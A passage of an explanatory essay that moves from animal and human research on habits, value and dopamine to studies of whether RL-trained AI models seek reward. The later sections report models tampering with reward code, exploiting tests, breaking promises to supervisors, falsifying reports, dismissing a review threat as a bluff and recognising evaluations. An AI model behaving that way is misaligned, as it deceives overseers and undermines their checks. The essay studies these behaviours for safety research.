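The matching subject earns no more than one that never chooses B. For the matching subject, both options pay 0.03 rewards per choice on average. But an extra choice of A adds 0.03 rewards, while an extra choice of B adds less than 0.001, because it mostly collects rewards that a later choice of B would have collected anyway. A maximiser has to compare these marginal gains, whereas a matcher responds only to the averages.

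Herrnstein and Gene Heyman ran an experiment of this kind in 1979, in which four pigeons chose between an interval schedule and a ratio schedule. The birds came close to matching, and so earned about 60 fewer rewards an hour than they could have.

Defenders of maximisation replied that pigeons also value rest. A ratio schedule pays only for pecking, while an interval schedule's timer runs even when the bird does nothing, so a bird that prefers the interval schedule may be giving up food for leisure. Green, Rachlin and Hanson (1983), in *Matching and Maximizing with Concurrent Ratio-Interval Schedules*, removed most of the interval schedule's leisure advantage by replacing the timer with a count of pecks. Pecks on one key advanced only that key's count, while pecks on the other advanced both. A maximiser should strongly favour the second key, and the pigeons did show a bias towards it. This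 suggests that pigeons can respond to such trade-offs, although the bias is weaker evidence of maximising than earning food at the highest possible rate would be.

Heyman and Herrnstein answered in 1986 with a replication in which both schedules required the same effort. According to Behaviorist Book Club's *More on concurrent interval-ratio schedules*, the birds still matched.

Another reply is that the schedules themselves produce matching. The thesis *Matching and Maximizing on Concurrent Variable-Interval, Variable-Ratio Schedules* simulated different preferences on a computer and found matching regardless of preference. This can't be true of every schedule and pattern of choice. In Prelec's example, a subject that chooses B once in thirteen trials (8% of its choices) gets 39% of its rewards from B.

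Prelec concluded that animals are insensitive to marginal gains, which would also count against theories in which they maximise a mixture of food and leisure. The experiments make it unlikely that animals generally earn food at the highest possible rate, but theories that include leisure are harder to refute unless researchers fix the value of rest in advance.

### People between matching and maximising

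In *probability matching*, choices follow each option's chance of reward instead of the rewards earned. For example, a rat presses the left lever 60% of the time because left gives food on 60% of presses and right on 40%. This does not obey Herrnstein's law. The rat gets 69% of its food from the left lever, so under the law it would press left more often, and each increase would raise the left lever's share of the food further.

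Szlak, Aberg and Paz (2021), in *Suboptimal and trait-like reinforcement learning strategies correlate with midbrain encoding*, studied 77 people who chose repeatedly between two shapes. In some conditions, one shape gave the better outcome 85% of the time and the other 15%. Probability matching, which means choosing each shape as often as it gives the better outcome, succeeds on $0.85^2 + 0.15^2$, or about 75%, of these trials, while always choosing the better shape succeeds on 85%.

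In a model that blends the rat's two learning rules, a learner comes closer to maximising the less it learns from bad outcomes. People ranged from probability matching to maximising, and each person tended to use a similar strategy across nine conditions. Among the 60 people scanned during the task, those closer to probability matching showed a stronger link between midbrain activity and worse-than-predicted outcomes. A brain can therefore learn from reward prediction errors without finding the choice that brings the most reward.

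### Whether an action depends on its result

How fast an animal earns rewards doesn't show why it acts. *Outcome devaluation* tests whether an action depends on the current value of its result. An experimenter trains a rat to press a lever for sugar pellets, then removes the lever and makes the pellets unattractive, for example by following them with a drug that makes the rat ill. The lever then returns but delivers nothing, so the rat can't learn to press less from getting pellets it now dislikes. If it still presses less than a rat whose pellets have kept their value, it must be combining the knowledge that pressing brings pellets with the knowledge that pellets are now unpleasant.

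In 1982 Christopher Adams gave some rats 100 rewarded lever presses before devaluation and others 500. Afterwards, the rats with 100 presses pressed less than rats whose pellets had kept their value, while the rats with 500 pressed about as much. Psychologists call the first kind of behaviour *goal-directed* and the second a *habit*.

The less-trained rats were pressing to get pellets, which is evidence that they had a motive. But the result doesn't suggest that they wanted whatever signal pellets produce in their brains.

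Insensitivity to devaluation is harder to interpret because Adams's result fits two explanations. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* describes the common view that habits come from model-free learning. A Q-learning agent that has learned that waiting is worth 1.8 keeps this estimate even if the reward of 2 loses its value elsewhere, because it updates the estimate only when it waits again. On this view, the well-trained rat still chooses by value, but its estimate is out of date. The other explanation is that the rat has pressed the lever so often that seeing it now triggers the press, without any estimate of value.

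Whether an action looks habitual can also depend on how strongly its outcome is devalued. *Expected Value of Control and the Motivational Control of Habitual Action* (Eder and Dignath, 2019) reviews experiments in which a cue associated with an outcome prompts an action that earns that outcome. The cue still had this effect after weak devaluation, such as letting subjects eat their fill, but strong and complete devaluation substantially disrupted it. Some apparent habits may therefore be goal-directed actions whose goal has kept part of its value.

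### Habits without values

In Miller, Shenhav and Ludvig's *Habits without Values*, habits form because each action directly strengthens the tendency to repeat it in the same situation. Let $h$ be the strength of an action's habit, from 0 to 1, and let $\alpha$ be the learning rate. A simple rule of this kind is:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha\,(x - h)$$

Here $x$ is 1 if the animal has just taken the action and 0 if it has taken another. The difference $x - h$ is an *action prediction error*, which measures how unexpected the action was. With a learning rate of 0.2, an $h$ that starts at 0.5 rises to 0.6 the first time the animal takes the action and to 0.68 the second time. The rule has no reward term, so the habit grows by the same amount whether or not the action brings food.

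A habit-learning rule that ignores outcomes can't discover a good action, so another process has to choose well first. For the same reason, once that process has chosen the action for long enough to form a habit, the habit persists after the outcome is devalued.

The theory predicts that repetition should build habits even when value stays the same. Nebe, Kretzschmar and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing Human Habits in the Lab*, tested this in people by varying how often they made each response independently of its value. The more often people chose a response in training, the stronger their habit was in a later test, and these habits had little relation to value-based measures of habit.

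*Hierarchical Action Control* describes evidence on the other side, from an experiment in which rats learned two sequences of actions, each with its own outcome. When one outcome was devalued, the rats performed the sequence that led to it less often, but they made the individual responses as often as before, so those responses looked like habits. A rat may choose a whole sequence for its outcome and then carry out the parts automatically, so a test that counts only individual responses can miss that the rat is pursuing a goal.

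### Looking for values in the brain

If animals choose by comparing action values, some part of the brain should represent those values. Many studies have reported neurons that do this in the *striatum*, a region deep in the brain that receives signals from dopamine neurons. Researchers estimate an animal's action values by fitting a Q-learning model to its choices, then look for neurons whose firing rises or falls with exactly one of those values.

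Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein (2018), in *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered*, found two serious problems with this method. The first is that an action value changes gradually as the animal learns, while a neuron's firing rate may drift slowly for unrelated reasons. Two quantities that change slowly often appear to be related when they are not, just as the price of bread and a child's height may rise together for years.

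They simulated neurons that really did represent an action value, and the standard test detected 42% of them. They then simulated neurons whose firing wandered at random, and the test wrongly identified 42% of these as well. It also found "action-value neurons" in recordings that had nothing to do with the simulated task:

| Recording | Neurons wrongly identified |
|---|---|
| Motor cortex of a monkey in an unrelated experiment | 36% |
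| Auditory cortex of anaesthetised rats | 23% |

Under a stricter test, a neuron counts as an action-value neuron only if its activity tracks the action values from its own session better than those from other sessions. When Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein applied this test to earlier recordings from rats, the share of action-value neurons fell from 32% to 3.6%.

The other problem is that neurons that appear to represent action values may instead represent the probability of choosing an action. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated an agent trained by policy gradient, which stores no action values, and gave it neurons that represented only its probability of choosing one action. Of these neurons, 38% passed the standard test for action-value neurons, because an action that the agent chooses more often usually has a higher estimated value too.

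Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, replied with recordings from rats in a maze and monkeys that chose between rewards at different delays. They argued that comparing sessions can be too strict a test, because sessions often have similar patterns of reward and therefore similar action values. Even with this test, they found more action-value neurons than chance would produce in several areas, including parts of the striatum, and they found them in more areas with other tests that allowed for slow drift. In the monkey experiments, the values varied randomly from trial to trial, which avoided the problem of slowly changing values.

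Drift alone therefore can't explain all the reported signals. The second problem is harder to dismiss. Shin and colleagues used the difference between two action values to stand for the policy, and found neurons whose activity was related to the action values, their difference and their sum. This is evidence that the population doesn't represent only the policy, but neurons can carry information about value that the animal doesn't use to choose.

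Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, go further and consider the possibility that the brain doesn't represent value at all. Economists infer value from choices, so a neuron's activity can vary with this inferred value without encoding it. This is a good reason not to treat a correlation as proof, but experiments that change neural activity could still show that the brain represents value. *Values encoded in orbitofrontal cortex are causally related to economic choices* reports a causal link between value and choice in the region that Hayden and Niv discuss.

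### A dopamine signal for unexpected actions

The best physical evidence for value-free learning comes from mice. In *Dopaminergic action prediction errors serve as a value-free teaching signal*, Greenstreet, Martinez Vergara and colleagues (2025) trained thirsty mice to start each trial by poking their noses into a central port. The mice then heard a burst of overlapping tones, and had to go to a port on one side if most tones were high and to the port on the other side if most were low. The correct port gave them water.

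The researchers measured dopamine in two parts of the striatum. In the *ventral striatum*, it behaved like the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning. In the *tail of the striatum*, at the back, it rose when a mouse moved towards the side opposite the recorded half of the brain, and hardly responded to water. The two signals changed in different ways:

| Change | Response to movement in the tail | Response to the sound in the ventral striatum |
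|---|---|---|
| The mouse learns the task | Shrinks | Grows, after an initial fall |
| The mouse makes the same correct choice for the same sound again | Smaller | Larger |
| White noise replaces a familiar sound | Larger | Smaller |

The tail signal behaved as an action prediction error should. As a mouse learns to go left after a high tone, that movement becomes less surprising, so the error should shrink. It should grow again when the same movement follows an unfamiliar noise. Changes in speed and turning angle did not account for the signal's decline during learning. The tail signal also did not change significantly when the reward was larger or smaller than expected, whereas the ventral signal did.

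Greenstreet and colleagues then tested whether mice learn from the signal. They used light to trigger dopamine release in the tail of the striatum as the mouse made its choice, on trials where the sound favoured the side opposite the stimulated half of the brain. Over a session, the mice became biased towards that side. The light did not affect the choice during which it came on, so it was not directly making them choose that side. Stimulation when the outcome arrived did not affect their choices either, and mice did not seek out or avoid places where they received it.

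The natural signal was related to behaviour in a similar way. After a larger response in the tail, a mouse was more likely to repeat its choice, and its next path was more like the previous one.

Damage to the tail of the striatum before training slowed learning and lowered the best performance the mice reached. Removing only the dopamine neurons that supply it had the same effects, without slowing the mice's movements. According to the Sainsbury Wellcome Centre's *Scientists discover new way the brain learns* (2025), an account by the laboratory's institute, damaged and healthy mice learned alike until they were right on about 60–70% of trials, after which the healthy mice did better. Silencing output neurons in the tail had little effect early in training and a growing effect once mice were right more than 65% of the time.

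A computer model with two learning systems, one that learned from reward and a value-free one that repeated past choices, reproduced this pattern. The value-free system alone stayed at chance because it kept repeating its initial random choices. The reward-based system could master the task alone, but it learned faster with the value-free system. If the reward-based system's preferences faded once rewards became predictable, the value-free system gradually took over. In that case, the expert mouse repeats what earned water in the past without using an estimate of how much water it will get.

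Nathaniel Daw, a neuroscientist at Princeton, told The Transmitter that the mouse study lacks an important test (*Some dopamine neurons signal default behaviors to reinforce habits*). He would like to see dopamine fall when a mouse doesn't take an action its brain predicted, as it does in monkeys when expected juice doesn't come. Marcus Stephenson-Jones, who led the study, replied that holding back an action often involves tensing muscles, which might itself produce a positive signal.

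The difficulty may be real, but Daw's request is reasonable because, in the habit rule, an action's strength falls when the animal does something else, so a complete action prediction error must have a negative part. Greenstreet and colleagues also compared their recordings with models of movement, novelty and salience, and none fitted as consistently as the action prediction error. But the tail of the striatum also responds to threats such as puffs of air, perhaps through a separate group of dopamine neurons. The team is still testing whether habits need the movement signal.

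### Working memory and habit in people

A similar split between two processes may explain how people learn from reward. Collins (2025), in *A habit and working memory model as an alternative account*, analysed seven datasets with 594 participants. In the main task, people saw between two and six pictures, one at a time, and learned by trial and error which of three keys was correct for each. They could hold the answers for two or three pictures in *working memory*, the small store of information a person can keep in mind, but with six they had to rely more on a slower process, which researchers had assumed was model-free reinforcement learning.

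Collins tested this assumption by looking at mistakes. Say the second key is correct for a picture, and someone has pressed the first key three times and the third key once. If they have learned from those failures, their next mistake should more often be the third key. People showed this pattern when there were few pictures. With six pictures, the pattern disappeared in four of the five datasets that included six, and late in learning in two datasets, people were more likely to repeat the mistake they had made more often. Random pressing couldn't explain this, because enough random pressing to hide the pattern would have made people much less accurate than they were.

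Models that combined working memory with reinforcement learning failed to reproduce these mistakes. Even if failures had no effect on the reinforcement learning part, working memory still steered the model away from past errors. Matching the data required a process that favoured repeating them. In the best model, the slow process strengthened whichever key the person pressed, equally whether the feedback was "correct" or "incorrect". This model fitted best in all six datasets from the main task, after a penalty for extra parameters, and also in a seventh in which the feedback was sometimes misleading.

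Neither part does well alone when there are many pictures, since working memory forgets and results don't affect the habit. But they can succeed together. Suppose working memory controls half the choices and is right 90% of the time, while the habit controls the other half and picks each key in proportion to how often the person has pressed it. If $c$ is the long-run share of all choices that are correct, then $c = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5c$, so $c$ is also 0.9. The habit becomes as accurate as working memory, and in most experiments it would look like a process that learns from reward.

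Collins found no evidence of standard model-free learning in these data, but did not rule it out. A model with working memory, habit and reinforcement learning fitted worse, yet could still reproduce the pattern of mistakes. Other tasks may depend more on slowly learned values. Collins also notes that the choices people make much later, without feedback or help from working memory, fit standard reinforcement learning.

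People who choose among four options with varying payoffs also seem to use memory. *AI-Discovered Cognitive Models Reveal Novel Insights into Human and Animal Learning* describes a program found by AI that replaces the stored value of the chosen option with the latest reward instead of adjusting it gradually. The values of the other options drift towards the recent average. This counts against gradual learning about the chosen option, but the program still uses stored values to choose.

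### What reward prediction errors still explain

Value-free learning needs another mechanism to find the rewarding action in the first place. In the mouse model, reward prediction errors do this, and the simulated mice never learned the task without them. In real mice, stimulating dopamine in the ventral striatum made them favour the stimulated port when they could choose freely, but stimulating it in the tail of the striatum did not.

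Reward prediction errors explain how dopamine responds to the amount of reward, as well as why its response shifts from juice to the signal that predicts it. *Dopamine Reward Prediction Error Responses Reflect Marginal Utility* compared a gamble between 0.5 and 0.8 ml with one between 0.1 and 1.2 ml. Both average 0.65 ml, but the animal's earlier choices implied that the second had the higher expected utility. A temporal-difference model that learned from the animal's recorded dopamine responses also gave the second gamble the higher value. A signal for unexpected actions could not explain this, because such a signal doesn't depend on the size of the reward.

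Dopamine can also signal errors in predicting events other than reward. Costa, Shimbo and colleagues (2025), in *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, recorded dopamine while rats learned that one neutral cue followed another, before either was linked to food. Dopamine release varied with errors in predicting these cues, and later with errors in predicting reward. Some of what looks like a system for maximising reward may therefore be a more general system for learning what comes next.

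## Whether AI systems trained by reinforcement learning pursue reward

Researchers can test more directly in AI systems than in animals whether an agent is motivated by reward, because they know exactly what earned reward and can compare copies of the same system saved at different stages of training.

Older evidence gave little sign that trained systems pursue reward. In the best-known case, which Langosco and colleagues reported in 2022, an agent trained on the game CoinRun learned to run right instead of seeking the coin. But this agent was trained only on the game, so unlike a language model, it could not have learned what reward is.

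In 2024 Anthropic tested whether a language model would tamper with its reward. Researchers first trained the model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious specification gaming, then gave it access to the code that computed its reward. The model changed the code in well under 1% of about 33,000 trials. Turner counts this as support for the forecast that ordinary training will not produce systems that mainly pursue the reward signal. A model that pursued reward above everything else should have changed the code far more often, unless it usually failed to notice that it could.

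### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A model can be reward-seeking without tampering. Højmark and colleagues, who work at OpenAI and the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, therefore measure how much a model's behaviour changes when its beliefs about the grader change. The test uses the same logic as outcome devaluation in rats. A model that writes code to score well with its grader should write different code once it believes the grader rewards something else.

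The easiest way to change a model's beliefs is to put a statement about the grader in the prompt, but a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one transcript, a model had to choose between users' preferences and a grader's. It sided with the users because it reasoned that graders would reward that choice, so its reward-seeking looked like loyalty to users.

Højmark and colleagues instead trained the beliefs into the model with *synthetic document fine-tuning*. For each false belief, they generated about 4,600 documents that treated it as true, such as news articles, textbooks and company memos. One belief was that OpenAI's grader gives higher scores to programs that use double quotation marks. The documents described what graders or people prefer but never how AI models behave, so the model had no behaviour to copy.

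Seeing a model's behaviour change after it learns one new belief is not enough to show that it pursues reward. If a model learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and starts using them, it may be trying to please the grader, or it may have inferred that users like them too. In early experiments, a model trained to please OpenAI's leadership made a similar inference. When it learned of an invented European law that required a certain coding style, it concluded that the leadership must support the law and adopted the style.

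The solution is to train two copies of the model on opposite sets of beliefs. One copy learns that the grader prefers double quotation marks and users prefer single ones, and the other learns the reverse. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a short account of the research, define the result as:

$$\text{Grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

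Here $f$ is the feature, such as double quotation marks, $G$ is the grader and $D$ is whoever disagrees with it. Suppose the first copy uses double quotation marks in 90% of its programs and the second in 30%. The gap is then 60 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed users' preferences over the grader's would have a negative gap. If the documents only drew attention to double quotation marks, both rates would rise and the gap would stay near zero.

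To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model with downloadable weights: one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right target for all three. For example, when the grader's preference conflicted with the users', the version trained to please the grader favoured the grader by 81 points.

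The check worked less well on three other sets of tasks, where the version trained to please users still slightly favoured the grader, although less than the original model did. Højmark and colleagues explain that the original model already favoured the grader and that this version had learned its preference least well. This is plausible, but the result suggests that the method is better at detecting a change in a model's leanings than at establishing whether the model puts the user's or the grader's preferences first.

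### Promises that depend on the grader

Højmark and colleagues then applied the method to four checkpoints, or saved copies, from the reinforcement learning that gave OpenAI's o3 its capabilities. None had received safety training, so they may behave quite differently from the o3 that OpenAI released.

The first experiments used harmless choices of coding style. Between the earliest and latest checkpoints, the average gap in the grader's favour grew, whether the grader was set against users, OpenAI's leadership or the invented European law. The gaps between these other authorities changed comparatively little. This counts against the explanation that later checkpoints were simply better at absorbing documents, because that would have made them follow every authority more. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on some sets of tasks but small or uncertain on others.

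A second experiment concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, although it needed the tool to complete a programming task. One copy had learned that the grader rewards completing tasks at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and the other had learned the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise:

| Checkpoint | Grader believed to reward completion | Grader believed to reward honesty | Gap |
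|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In a test where the model could falsify a regulatory report, the gap was also small for the early checkpoint and large for the late one.

The late checkpoint had broken its promise at close to this 87% rate before it was given any new beliefs, so believing that the grader rewarded completion did not make it less honest, though believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it much more so. Perhaps it already assumed that graders reward completion, which would be a sensible conclusion from its training.

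These results are impressive because a model that just had a habit of finishing tasks would have broken its promise at similar rates under both beliefs. But they come from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and the fine-tuning might have changed more than the model's beliefs about its grader.

The experiments do not show why the late checkpoint sided with the grader. It might value the grader's approval for its own sake, seek it to protect some other goal, or treat the grader's standard as the definition of a good answer. Højmark and colleagues' definition covers all three motives, but Turner's forecast is about systems that mainly want reward for its own sake.

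### Models that learned to exploit tests

Redwood Research supplied two models that had learned, through reinforcement learning on programming tasks, to interfere with the tests that scored their work. Højmark and colleagues compared each with its original version on one choice of coding style. These are the average gaps in the grader's favour:

| Model | Original version | After learning to exploit tests |
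|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 points | 86 points |
| Kimi K2.5 | 2 points | 15 points |

This change suggests that the training made both models more responsive to graders in general. A narrow habit of interfering with tests would not explain it, because the documents never mentioned the exploits and the choice of style was unrelated to them. Redwood Research had separately formed the impression that gpt-oss-120b absorbed the training more thoroughly than Kimi K2.5, which fits the difference in the table.

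More recent results suggest that cheating itself may spread less widely. Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, trained the smaller gpt-oss-20b in programming environments where cheating earned reward. They then tested it on new programming tasks that it could pass only by cheating. Its cheating rate rose from 3% to 38% on one set of these tasks but only slightly on another. The rate also rose only slightly on simple writing tasks with exploitable scoring rules, although the model already cheated often on those before this training.

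If training had given the model a strong general desire for reward, we would expect a clearer rise on both sets of programming tasks. But a model might have such a desire and still fail to find an exploit in an unfamiliar setting, so the two studies do not contradict each other. Khursheed and colleagues also first trained some models to follow principles that included never gaming an evaluation. These models still learned to cheat on the programming tasks, though they cheated less than the others on the writing tasks.

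### An odd number or an even one

*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward* reports a simpler test on checkpoints from o3's training. The prompt contains an instruction to give one kind of number, odd or even, and a stray line implying that the other kind will earn reward, so the model can either follow the instruction or pursue the implied reward.

The late checkpoint followed the hint about reward more often than the early checkpoint or the released o3 did, across several wordings of the instruction. It did not follow the hint when the hint described a cost or a loss instead of a reward, so it was not just obeying any hint it saw. It also followed a hint written in a programming language known for being hard to read, after working out the meaning step by step.

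The late checkpoint sometimes followed the hint even after warnings in the prompt that doing so would be misaligned, or that a person would review its reasoning if it disobeyed the instruction. In some transcripts, its reasoning included the conclusion that the threat of review was a bluff.

This test offers an unusually clear choice between reward and the user's request. But the choice of a number has almost no consequences, and a conspicuous hint can make the prompt look like a puzzle. A model might treat the word "reward" as a clue to the answer the puzzle's author really wants. The warnings make this reading less likely, though a model inclined to treat prompts as trick questions may discount them too.

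The test also prompted a debate about whether the late checkpoint sought reward for its own sake or as a means to something else. One commentator argued that a schemer, which seeks reward only to protect a long-term goal, would not take such obvious bait, because developers might then retrain it. The reply was that the checkpoint had little reason to expect this, since no training had yet penalised it for looking misaligned, and developers rarely retrain a model heavily because of its behaviour in a toy test. This reply is reasonable, so even blatant reward-seeking cannot rule out a further motive.

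### Reasoning about grading

*Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), a study by OpenAI, examined the written reasoning of o3's checkpoints. *Metagaming* means reasoning about how a task is scored or monitored when the task does not mention this. It became more common during capabilities training, in tests of both alignment and ability. In one test, it increased while the length of the model's reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning does not explain the trend.

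Later alignment training had mixed effects. The table shows the share of transcripts that contained metagaming:

| Test | Late checkpoint | Released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Admitting that a programming task is impossible | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Reporting measurements honestly under pressure | 54.9% | 2.7% |
| Doing its best on a quiz when a high score has bad consequences | 23.5% | 54.5% |

In the test about measurements, the rate of misaligned actions also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had become honest for good reasons or had learned not to write down its thoughts about oversight.

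Metagaming was very rare in ordinary use. Reviewers confirmed it in about 0.01% of a sample of OpenAI's internal conversations with Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03% of the model's turns in a sample from ChatGPT.

Højmark and colleagues point out that metagaming differs from reward-seeking, because a model can think about its grader and then ignore the grader's preferences. In one test in the metagaming study, the late checkpoint considered many more possibilities about what was rewarded than the early one, but the overall rate of misaligned actions hardly changed.

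### Representing the grader

A model can also take its grader into account without writing about it. Højmark and colleagues cite evidence from Anthropic's system cards, the company's reports on its new models. A monitor of Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of a sample of training episodes, even where the prompt did not mention grading and the model never wrote about it.

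For Claude Fable 5, Anthropic also changed the network's activity directly, a technique called *steering*. Researchers identified patterns of activity that corresponded to awareness of a grader and pushed the activity in the opposite direction. This changed the model's behaviour, and it earned less reward in training environments. The result is causal evidence that the model's representation of its grader helped it earn reward. Observation alone could not provide such evidence.

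However, the changes were mostly superficial. Steering reduced some habits of style and presentation that graders encouraged, and Anthropic did not see a large increase in misaligned behaviour. The patterns were also less active in ordinary use than in the relevant training environments. The experiment is therefore better evidence that the grader influences how the model presents its work than that pleasing the grader is the model's main goal.

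### Low rates of misbehaviour in newer models

Newer models misbehave less in tests, but they also recognise tests more often. *A Science of Scheming*, a page collecting Apollo Research's findings, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 0.17% of runs in September 2026, compared with 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But GPT-6 Astra mentioned that it might be under evaluation in 41–51% of samples. Because of this, and because it had three days for testing, Apollo Research concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment either way.

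Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Argon produced a similar result in October. It misbehaved much less than earlier models but mentioned being evaluated much more, and once greeted the evaluators who would read its reasoning. Such tests cannot distinguish a well-behaved model from a reward-seeking one that has noticed the test. Experiments that change a model's beliefs can tell them apart, but the published ones do not cover Argon or the model with the similar result.

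### Reflexes and flexible pursuit

Test results can be hard to reconcile with ordinary use. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same software. The model would be nearly useless if it cheated on every task, yet some programmers who use it every day say they never see it cheat. When they ask how to organise a piece of software, it discusses the options sensibly and does not search for a hidden answer.

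Some critics of the reward-seeking account therefore distinguish *reflexes* from *flexible pursuit*. A reflex is a behaviour that training rewarded so consistently that the model now produces it whether or not it serves any purpose. In flexible pursuit, the model changes its behaviour when circumstances change, to reach the same goal. Psychologists similarly distinguish habits from goal-directed actions. As in psychologists' tests, researchers can give the model evidence that its behaviour no longer works and see whether it stops.

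Many language models have irritating verbal habits, perhaps because graders liked them. If a user complains, the model may explain why the habit is irritating and then repeat it in the next paragraph. A model that was trying to please the user, or a grader who shared the user's taste, would stop. But a model that tries to get around a test, fails, and then finds another way is pursuing a goal flexibly.

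On this view, most of the annoying behaviour in ordinary use is reflex, and the systems flexibly pursue reward mainly when a task looks as if it will be graded. Such tasks tend to have a precise goal and an automatic score, with no person taking part. Similarly, someone who guessed what the examiners wanted at school does not usually look for a mark scheme at work.

Researchers who measure reward-seeking answer that their models did adapt, since the same checkpoint used opposite coding styles depending on what it believed the grader preferred. A fixed reflex could not produce this. They also say that other users see models cheat fairly regularly in everyday programming. Finally, they note that developers can use language models to grade open-ended work such as software design, so training may also have rewarded good advice in conversation.

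The critics accept that models sometimes adapt to what they think a grader wants, so the disagreement is mainly about how often and in what circumstances they do so. Højmark and colleagues also treat reward-seeking as a property of a model on a particular kind of task, and almost all their evidence comes from programming. Their results are therefore compatible with models pursuing reward in some settings but not others.

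One could test this by giving a model the same task with and without a visible score. Some users report informally that showing a model a score leads it to raise the number at the expense of the task's purpose, while describing the same criteria in words does not. The experiment would also have to vary the length of the task and the amount of human supervision, because graded tasks are often long and unsupervised, and Redwood Research noticed many of its examples of misbehaviour during long, unsupervised runs.

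### Turner's test

Turner set out in advance what would refute the forecast about reward. Somebody would have to publish a result about a system trained by reinforcement learning that meets three conditions:

- When it has a clear choice between more reward without completing the task and completing the task without more reward, the system chooses reward more than 70% of the time across a variety of tasks.
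- This behaviour comes from standard training, without instructions to maximise reward or examples of doing so.
- The system tries to influence the reward signal itself, for example by changing a stored score or deceiving the process that assigns reward.

None of the results so far meets all three:

| Result | Chose reward over the task | Came from standard training | Tried to influence the reward signal |
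|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's 2024 test | In well under 1% of trials | No, earlier tasks rewarded specification gaming | Yes, in those few trials |
| Late o3 checkpoint, promise | No, it broke the promise to complete the task | Yes, though researchers then changed its beliefs | No |
| Late o3 checkpoint, odd or even number | Sometimes, in one toy task | Yes | No |
| Redwood Research's two models | The style experiments did not offer this choice | Debatable, because the tasks rewarded exploits | Arguably, by interfering with tests |

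The promise experiment produced the highest rate of misbehaviour but is some way from meeting the conditions. The model acted as if it wanted to complete the task, and it deceived a supervisor rather than the process that assigned reward. The number test is closer to the choice that Turner describes, but a refutation would require the same behaviour in many different tasks.

Redwood Research's models come closest to meeting the condition about influencing the reward signal. They meet it only if the tests count as part of the process that assigns reward, rather than as part of the task. Even then, the models may have learned only that interfering with tests works in programming environments. To satisfy Turner, researchers would have to offer the models other ways of raising their reward in other kinds of task.

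Turner's forecast therefore still stands, but it is compatible with a model that tries to satisfy its grader in everything it does without interfering with the grader. The late o3 checkpoint is evidence that training for capabilities can move a model towards this behaviour, at least on programming tasks and before safety training.

Turner also made a second forecast, which is harder to refute because doing so requires evidence that the behaviour does not depend on text about AI in the model's training data, such as its appearance in a model trained without such text. The o3 experiments do not provide this evidence. The late checkpoint may have learned to side with its grader from reward alone, or reward may have strengthened a stereotype already learned from that text.
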